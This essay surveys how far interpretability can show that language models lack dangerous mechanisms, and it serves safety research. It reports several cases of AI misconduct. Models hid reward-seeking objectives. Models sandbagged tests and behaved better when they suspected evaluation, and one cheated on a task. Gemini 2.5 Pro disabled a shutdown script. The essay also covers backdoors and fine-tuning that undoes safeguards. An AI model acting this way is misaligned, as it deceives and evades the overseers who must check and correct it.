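Many explanations of language models use sparse autoencoders or transcoders as replacement networks. A proof about the features in these networks applies to the model only if the networks match it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate what can go wrong with a sentence about a "culture". The most active features first relate to growing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording that keeps the meaning, they relate to workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on these features would block the first version and allow the second.

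They tested how often such changes happen in five families of open-weight models. For each input, they listed the 20 most active features, then reworded the text and listed them again. With GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym changed more than half of the list in the worst-affected layer. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about two of the 20 remained.

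These experiments show that the features can change at least this much. To find out how much they could change at most, Ladner and Althoff used a method like Hadad's. They took the activations that a layer produces for various rewordings, drew a region around them, and bounded the largest difference between the layer and its replacement within that region. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved bound for the autoencoder was less than 1 for every number in the residual stream, but rewording the input changes the model's own residual stream by about that much. The gap was larger in later layers.

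The team then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with the proved bound as part of the training objective, which cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, they could prove only that two or three of the original top 20 features would stay in the top 20. This is a minimum, so more may stay. Features that drop out do not necessarily indicate a flaw in the autoencoder, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word substitutions, and a faithful replacement should sometimes change its features too.

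Each bound applies to one layer and to a region that Ladner and Althoff drew around activations they had observed. To guarantee something about a whole model, they would have to show that every output from one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. They have not shown this, and they estimate that the region they can handle for layer 6 is about five times too small.

### Finding the circuit in the first place

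The search for a circuit can be as difficult as the proof. Hadad and colleagues use a small network to illustrate one problem. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines its components' outputs by XOR, which cancels anything that appears twice. One component computes x₂ and two others each compute x₁, so the copies of x₁ cancel and the network always outputs x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time stops with all three and misses the simpler circuit that results from removing both copies.

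Hadad and colleagues proved that if a circuit must pass both of their tests at once, and the regions meet certain conditions, adding components cannot make it fail. The one-at-a-time search then does end with a circuit from which nothing more can be removed, though the network may contain a smaller one.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how the difficulty of such searches grows with the size of the network. Many of them are NP-hard. Some, which require finding a circuit with a property that holds for every input, belong to a class thought to be harder still, where even a correct guess can be hard to check. Restricting the network's depth or accepting an approximate answer often does not help. They also found easier versions, such as finding a circuit that would break if at least one of its components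 were removed. The number of tests this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of components.

These results are about the hardest possible networks to verify. Trained networks may be easier, just as the aircraft networks were easier than one would expect from the number of cases.

### Does every "never" have a short reason?

Hardness results leave open whether a convincing reason exists. A network might never produce some output even though the shortest proof of this is about as long as a list of every input. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, we would expect an explanation, even if nobody could give a full proof.

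In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed a precise version of this idea in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The proposal is about reversible logic circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits from which the input can always be recovered. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros makes the circuit C produce an output that also ends in n zeros.

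For a circuit that scrambles its input thoroughly, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and the chance that a random output also does is 2^(−n). The chance that none of them does is therefore roughly

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about a thousand of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The chance that none do is about 2 × 10^(−445). Yet some circuits never produce such an output from these inputs, and for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones.

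The conjecture is that there is a checking program V that takes a circuit C and an advice string π and runs in polynomial time.

- If P(C) is true, there is some π, no longer than a polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as the reason a circuit has this property. In effect, the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure with a short description, and that most random circuits have no such structure.

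The conjecture is much weaker than a claim that every true "never" has a proof, because it allows V to wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property. If V had to reject every such circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever a problem in NP has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

An example shows why this is necessary. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this kind will therefore have the property by chance, and V has to accept them. Only the result distinguishes them from the circuits of this kind that lack the property, so V will probably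 accept many of those too.

A language model could also avoid some output by luck. If it isn't very surprising that the model never produces the output, there may be no explanation beyond the fact that no input happened to produce it, even if the conjecture is true. The conjecture is unproved, and the Alignment Research Center suspects that standard mathematics can neither prove nor refute it.

### Arguments weaker than proof

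The Alignment Research Center wants to explain networks completely, but it does not expect to prove guarantees about large ones. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024 alongside the work on compact proofs, argues that a proof has to allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including ways that are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It proposes heuristic explanations instead, which give a best estimate from whatever structure someone has pointed out and treat everything else as unrelated until there is a reason not to.

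In the example with ten unexplained parts, a heuristic argument would treat the signs as independent and estimate that the wrong answer wins about 1% of the time. If someone later discovered that all ten parts respond to capital letters, the estimate would have to change, whereas no new fact about the network could overturn a valid proof.

We can measure how much such an explanation explains by counting surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly predicting a fair coin flip. The total surprise is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the surprise that remains after it is given. The organisation's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

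| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which is TRUE for three of its four possible inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other. The final OR gate therefore always receives one TRUE and outputs TRUE, so the explanation is now a proof. The explanation that cites only the OR gate is not a proof, but it still removes more than half the surprise.

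The approach has had some success on small problems. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at the Alignment Research Center, applied it to the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues had proved bounds on the errors. Wu estimated the errors instead, and his resulting estimates of accuracy were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds.

The organisation has since chosen a more concrete goal, which *ARC progress update* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling. This goal is based on the conjecture, stated in *Low probability estimation*, that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. There is evidence for this in simple cases. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Alignment Research Center researchers estimate the average output of untrained networks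 without running them, and their estimates for wide networks are more accurate than those from sampling.

Estimating an average is much easier than showing that something never happens, and untrained networks contain no learned mechanisms. In a trained network, assuming that unexplained parts are unrelated is most dangerous when training has coordinated them. This can happen with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the model misbehave when the input contains a particular trigger. An estimate that ignored the backdoor could be accurate for almost every input but wrong for inputs containing the trigger. The organisation therefore expects to have to build its explanations during training, so that they can account for whatever the model learns.

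## Can looking inside show that a model lacks a mechanism?

Some researchers hope to list everything a neural network can represent or compute, and to conclude that a behaviour cannot occur if nothing on the list would produce it. This is like taking a calculator apart, finding no clock in it, and concluding without pressing any buttons that it will never show the time.

Anthropic researchers called this enumerative safety in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but they didn't know how anyone could show this. They thought that identifying every feature in a network would be a large step towards saying that "certain types of circuits don't exist". The obstacle was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an essay by Anthropic's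 Chris Olah, still listed enumerative safety among the things the field might achieve if it overcame superposition.

The argument has three premises:

1. The list contains every feature and every computation in the network.
2. The labels correctly describe what the listed items do.
3. No combination of listed items produces the behaviour on any input in the set S.

If the premises are all true, the model never produces the behaviour on inputs in S, as long as its weights stay the same. The argument doesn't depend on a sample of prompts, and it would cover even mechanisms that no test had activated. But it allows no exceptions, because a single missing feature could be the one that produces the behaviour.

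### The part that autoencoders leave over

Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for making such a list. They split a model's activations x into

x = b + Σ_i a_i d_i + e,

where b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is how active that feature is, and e is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The list covers the features in the sum. If the model uses something in e, the list omits it.

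This remainder can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic reported that its autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. For *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones. Its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

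Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the remainder, so it isn't just noise. Larger autoencoders also mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may leave many of the same gaps.

Even an autoencoder that leaves only a tiny remainder could still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a hidden trigger appears in one token in a million and changes the activations by as much as they normally vary. An autoencoder that reproduced everything except this change would still explain about 99.9999% of the variance. Autoencoders are trained to have low average error, and including the trigger would barely lower it. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that, after working on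 autoencoders for much of 2024, they still find it unclear what a given error implies about what an autoencoder can be used for.

A commenter on Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round the problem by running only that part and discarding the rest, along with anything hidden in it. The list would then be complete by construction, though the GPT-4 result suggests that the remaining model might be much less capable. Another commenter replied that existing explanations covered roughly 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they dealt with. A further objection was that a reconstruction can carry unexplained information in the exact values of the activations, so running it does not guarantee that anyone understands it.

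### Features missing from the list

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Coverage was probably lower than those figures suggest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that about 65% of the 34 million entries in the largest dictionary never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 12 million, or 1.2% of a billion.

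The same study directly tests the argument from absence. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Anyone who took a missing feature to mean that the model did not know the borough would have been wrong about a dozen times.

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary of features. Anthropic estimated that researchers would need a dictionary with roughly a billion active features to find one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. This is a problem for safety because the behaviours people most want to rule out are often very rare in ordinary text.

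Two dictionaries for the same model can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If features were like fish and all equally easy to catch, a 30% overlap would imply a total of

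131,000 / 0.3 ≈ 437,000.

Some features are surely harder to find than others, which would make this estimate too low.

But features may not be separate units the way fish are. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others only described the same information more finely. The team could also break features down further, for example splitting one for Einstein into parts related to scientists, Germany and fame. Two dictionaries can therefore contain different features without either having missed anything, because they divide the same activations differently. This weakens the estimate and makes it harder to say what items a complete list should contain.

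### Trusting the labels

Nobody can label 12 million features by hand, so researchers use language models, which work mostly from passages on which each feature is active. If 99% of the labels were right, 120,000 would be wrong. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh makes the related complaint that a model used to describe activations in words can hallucinate the thoughts people want to monitor.

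A label based on when a feature is active may also miss what the feature does. Researchers can check this by amplifying the feature and observing the output. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. But this check covers only the prompts researchers try. A circuit that is inactive on familiar inputs might have a label that fits every passage anyone has examined but misses what the circuit does on other inputs.

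Deception poses a more basic difficulty because the relevant features will be on the list. A model that can write a detective story has to represent lying. In the discussion of his post, Nanda says that making an AI incapable of imitating a deceptive human is probably impossible and probably undesirable. He wants instead to detect a model actively scheming against the people who operate it. Finding a feature for lies doesn't show that a model is scheming, and the argument from absence would have to show that no circuit ever uses such features to scheme.

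A model can also behave harmfully without having any feature with a sinister label. Another commenter points out that an AI might take control of people because it judged that this was good for them. Someone who searched that AI's features for hatred of humans would not find any.

Some mechanisms may be impossible to find by inspection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours cannot be found by feasible inspection of a network's weights.

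### Behaviour without a part of its own

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer say that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was fair and would have helped an opponent predict the program's moves, but no part of the program represented that aim. The tendency came from many rules that were each about something else. Someone who checked the rules one by one for a preference about queens would have concluded that the program had none.

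Networks can do the same thing on a much smaller scale. Suppose two features have activations a and b between 0 and 1, and a later unit computes

ReLU(a + b − 1.5).

The unit outputs 0.5 when both features are at 1, but it stays at zero when only one feature is active, whatever that feature's value. Turning the features up one at a time within their normal range would not reveal this interaction. Twelve million features form about 70 trillion pairs, and a behaviour may depend on more than two features at once.

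Researchers would not have to test every combination of features. The weights show which features can affect a given unit, and most pairs probably have no interesting joint effect. But a model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so features active in one sentence can influence features in the next through the text. Instructions for making a weapon might combine features for ordinary chemistry, ordinary English and answering questions in numbered steps, none of which would stand out in a list of the model's features.

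Nanda's discussion raises this worry too. Even if we understood 99.9% of a model, the rest might be a long tail of small heuristics, and one reply says it would be hard to know what could emerge from combining many things that make sense individually. Listing a model's parts doesn't account for these combinations. Proof methods do so by covering all of them at once, which is why they require so much computation.

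### Audits with something to find

Researchers can test how well a search works by hiding something for it to find. Amodei describes an exercise in which one group at Anthropic gave a model a flaw and other groups had to identify it. Several succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, even by exploiting that system's known mistakes, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

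This is encouraging, but three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37% at the 95% level. All three teams examined the same model, so their results provide little evidence about other kinds of flaws. They also had the training data as well as the weights, so comparing them with the fourth team does not show how much interpretability contributed by itself.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging Detection*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, describes a harder exercise. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried ten methods of identifying those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that used only the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Classifiers that used the models'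 activations were more promising, but the first team had also trained the models to have other behaviours that made these classifiers less effective.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too readily to users. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that looked inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent varied prompts and analysed the answers. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results, which suggests that an investigator can have the right evidence and not know how to use it.

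In all these exercises, researchers planted the flaws, usually through a short period of extra training. A flaw that developed gradually over all of training might be spread more widely through the network. Someone examining a real model also has no list of its flaws to check against, so if they find nothing after a week, they cannot tell whether they have finished or should keep looking.

### What a clean search is worth

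A search that finds nothing can still be good evidence. Suppose the probability that a model contains some mechanism is p before the search, and a search would find the mechanism with probability s if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing the probability is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

With p at 10%, the result depends heavily on s.

| Chance that the search would find the mechanism | Probability of the mechanism after a clean search |
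|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 100% | 0% |

Only the last row rules out the mechanism, and that row requires a search that cannot miss it. The three premises of the argument from absence are meant to guarantee such a search. If they are only approximately true, the argument belongs in one of the higher rows. It may still be useful, since a fall from 10% to 2.7% in the probability that the model has the mechanism could change a decision about whether to release it.

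Repeating the search helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. If two independent searches each had a 75% chance of finding the mechanism and both failed, the probability that the model has it would fall to 0.7%. But if both used the same dictionary and the mechanism was missing from it, the second search would miss it too.

In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda discussed the hope of detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time. Taken literally, this means a 19% chance of missing a concept on one occasion, if that concept is as likely to be covered as any other. Over many occasions, the chance of missing it every time falls toward 10% but no lower, because a tenth of the concepts are never detected. Wiblin wrote in his summary of the interview that this much coverage should help people muddle through if they combine it with other methods.

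In practice, nobody knows s. Audits with planted flaws give some idea of it, but only for similar flaws. s would be lowest for a mechanism that training had made hard for researchers' tools to detect, and such a mechanism would be among the most dangerous.

### When a model suspects a test

Internal evidence has become more important because behavioural tests have become harder to trust. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

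Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency, and that a model with this tendency would show it in half of all tests if it did not suspect it was being tested. By the formula above, one clean test lowers the probability to 5.3%. If such a model instead suspects 96% of tests and never shows the tendency in those, it will show it in only 2% of all tests, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.8%.

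That is the worst case, because a model can consider that it is being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of a test affects behavior by having an AI investigator examine its models' internal states during an audit. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge then scored each transcript on whether this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. The judge concluded that it had in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, 36% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% from Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

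A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

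Looking inside lets researchers act on the problem as well as measure it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. As Nanda and colleagues recount, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. This only partly suppressed the recognition, but the rate rose to about 8%.

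The rate in ordinary use may not be 8%, because subtracting a direction can also disturb other things. But the experiment refuted the claim that the model would never show the behaviour, which the tests alone seemed to support. If the rate had stayed at zero, that would have been much weaker evidence for the claim than the 8% was against it, because the remaining awareness might have been enough to prevent the behaviour.

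Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception, also describes evaluation awareness as a challenge for testing. Access to a model's internals does not fully remove the problem, because an investigator who reads activations during a test sees only what the model computes then. A mechanism that operates only outside tests may be inactive. To find it, the investigator has to study the weights or find a way to activate it.

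The usual alternative is to monitor models in use, typically by having another AI review their actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

### How reliable could it become?

Amodei hopes researchers will eventually be able to give a model a kind of brain scan that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He also thinks looking inside might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably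 detect most model problems by 2027.

He mainly argues that there is no good substitute for looking inside a model. Asking a model whether it is deceptive, he says, is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The field had also moved quickly. A year before he wrote, nobody could identify millions of concepts inside a model or trace the steps by which it reached an answer.

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he changed his mind. By highly reliable he means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he is not sure of the exact figure. He accepts that faking internal thoughts seems harder than faking outputs, but he thinks people who make this argument have been strict about the flaws of behavioural tests and lenient about those of interpretability, such as superposition and autoencoder errors. When a commenter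 mentioned classifiers that had detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy, Nanda answered that he would be shocked if such methods gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs with a new generation of models.

He still wants people to work on interpretability. A method that misses many things is useful if it sometimes catches what other methods miss, as the calculation about two searches illustrates. He also says his pessimism is a forecast about research by humans, and that he can't predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems working on the problem might discover.

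The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Amodei's scan would find most problems with high probability, but he doesn't promise to prove that a model has none. Nanda added a note to his post acknowledging that Amodei had not made the strongest claim Nanda was arguing against. They still disagree about how high the probability could get. The audits so far favour Nanda's view of present methods, but they can't settle the disagreement because Amodei's bet runs until the 2030s.

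One of Nanda's readers suggests that researchers might not need to check every feature. On this view, a nearly aligned AI will either help people make its successors more aligned or secretly work to preserve its own goals. Researchers could find out which is happening by looking for a high and rising level of deception. This would make the task far easier, if there are only two possibilities and the deception is widespread enough to detect.

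In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear result, using whatever method was simplest. One reason was that the team had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, and they mostly did not. Autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal in an audit.

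The team gives an example that did not require looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, though its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers told it clearly that shutting down came first, it always complied. This result supports confusion as the explanation of the behaviour, which was all the team needed, but it does not show that the model has no mechanism for resisting shutdown in other situations.

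One critic of the pragmatic approach, yogesh, thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result, and that the pragmatic approach blurs the two. Other critics fear that researchers who pursue only modest gains will never make the discoveries a real solution would need. Nanda's team says that ambitious work should continue and might succeed, but that more people should do pragmatic work.

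Another group of researchers thinks that interpretability should aim for claims that hold without exception inside a precisely defined domain. They regard proving that a model will never produce harmful output as hopeless, but a narrower claim might be that a certain part of a network cannot activate a forbidden feature on any input in the domain. Software engineers already prove claims of this kind, such as that one routine in a web browser never reads memory it shouldn't, even though they can't prove that the whole browser will never crash.

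Such a proof has an advantage over the argument from absence because it does not require a complete list of everything in the model. If a second mechanism could produce the forbidden result inside the domain, the proof would fail, and the attempt might turn up an input that produces that result. However, the domain has to be defined, which is easy for "all sequences of four numbers" but not for "all requests for help with a weapon". The proofs achieved so far cover small networks or small regions around particular inputs. When a proof is about a replacement network, the replacement's errors must also be bounded.

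Even a perfect inspection describes only one particular set of weights. One of Nanda's commenters expects AI systems to keep learning while people use them, which could quickly make any interpretation out of date. Nanda replied that he would expect this to matter only if the extra training were a sizeable fraction of the original, and that developers would then have the resources to repeat the analysis. He may be right about the tools, which would need only occasional adjustment. A conclusion that a model lacks a mechanism is less secure, because a small amount of training might be enough to add it.

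## Does an inability survive retraining or extra computation?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and developers keep retraining their own models. A claim about what a model cannot do may therefore have to cover altered versions of it. It may also have to cover long runs in which the model writes out its reasoning or uses other software, since these let the same weights perform much more computation.

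### When a model counts as able

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* begins with the account of "can" that Harding and Sharadin think most researchers assume. On this account, which resembles Lewis's, a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions, including the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing tokens. Reliability matters because a program that picked every token at random might produce a correct proof, but nobody would say it could do mathematics.

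Harding and Sharadin object that even reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. Similarly, a man might tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries only because the forgeries he sees are all in worse condition.

They therefore propose a conditional analysis. A model M is able to do a task if there is some set of conditions in which the following holds reliably across requests for the task:

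if M's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, then M succeeds.

Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed by "trying", a word used loosely here, without assuming that models have intentions. In the main test, an output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. A model that always says 57 fails the first condition, and one told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A model that always gave a sum one too high would meet both, so a wrong answer can still count as an attempt.

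Researchers can then discard the outputs that were not attempts and see how often the rest were right. This helps explain what happens when developers train a model on people's preferences so that it refuses harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly leaves the model's abilities alone and makes it attempt harmful tasks less often. They point out that this training is short compared with the training before it, and that further training or a clever prompt can easily undo its effects.

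The hardest case for Harding and Sharadin's analysis is a model that never tries. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin answer that they could also require some action leading to the result to be practically available to the model. They suggest measuring availability by how probable the model makes the action.

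The amendment gives a sensible result for prompts, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe to publish, because the model, which produces no hate speech on any input, may produce plenty after someone briefly retrains it. Once we specify which inputs and alterations we mean, little disagreement remains about the word "can".

Also, no test of outputs can distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin accept this and say that finding out what an output is directed at may require looking inside the model.

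### How much alteration to allow

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model. But if very little fine-tuning produces a behaviour, they count this as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation required could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

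Let A_k be the set of networks that at most k steps of further training could produce from a given model. A_0 contains only the model itself, and each later set includes the earlier ones, so an inability that holds throughout A_1000 also holds throughout A_10. We want to know the smallest k for which some network in A_k shows the behaviour. A successful training run gives an upper limit on that k, but a failed run gives no strict lower limit, because different data or settings might have worked.

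The verdict on a single model can change several times as more alterations are allowed. After unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, a model may fail the standard test, but a change of prompt may be enough to show that it can still answer the questions. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten certain facts, but different questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. The researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

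Brief fine-tuning often elicits a behavior that no prompt can. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning consistently undoes existing tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred steps. The only inabilities that survive full retraining are those that come from the architecture, such as the inability of later words to affect earlier logits.

### Hidden knowledge

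Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, offered an early explanation of why a little further training can restore abilities that a model seemed to have lost. They found that fine-tuning rarely changed a network's underlying capabilities and usually added a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of them. When they trained the network further on a task that needed a wrapped capability, the network began using it again after only a few steps. They warned that developers could remove a safety wrapper by accident while training a model for something else.

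A small calculation shows why a wrapper is fragile. Suppose a model chooses among four answers, and knowing a fact adds 5 to the right answer's logit while the others stay at 0. The right answer then has a probability of

e^5 / (e^5 + 3) ≈ 98%.

If the model never learned the fact, the probability of the correct answer is 25%. It is also 25% if the model knows the fact but a later unit subtracts 5 from the score of whichever answer the earlier layers favour. Over a thousand such questions, the two models behave identically. But to get them all right, the first model would have to learn a thousand facts, while the second would only need training to disable one unit.

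Units that suppress other activity also occur in networks that have not undergone unlearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), which studies unlearning in small networks, describes "negative neurons" that cancel spurious activations.

Definitions based on behaviour don't capture this distinction well. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A wrapped capability that only training can release fits neither description well. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead classifies tasks by the model's chance of success within a fixed computing budget, which would put the two models in the example in the same class.

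In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellows programme, compared public language models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity with the original models, neuron by neuron. For each neuron, they compared what activated it and what it contributed to the output. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

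According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and some models scored close to 25%, as if guessing, when they had to name a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

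These rankings alone do not prove that the knowledge survived, because a model can sometimes pick the right answer without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a related biology test. The models' internal activity provides stronger evidence. In some of the cybersecurity models, text about the subject set off activity that disrupted the rest of the computation, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. In others, the right answer emerged in the middle layers and later layers suppressed it. Intervening on these changes in several models brought back some of the suppressed answers. The intervention contained no information about cybersecurity, so the answers must have come from what the models already knew.

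Actually removing a fact takes more work. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. 凤凰网 reports that the number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of 18 facts. When they disabled neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. A neuron can also contribute to several facts. One helps the model recall "John" both in the name of a password-cracking tool and as the author of the fourth Gospel, so deleting it to remove the first fact might damage the second.

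The parts of a network that unlearning changes therefore matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that the robustness of unlearning differs starkly depending on how researchers choose the components they train.

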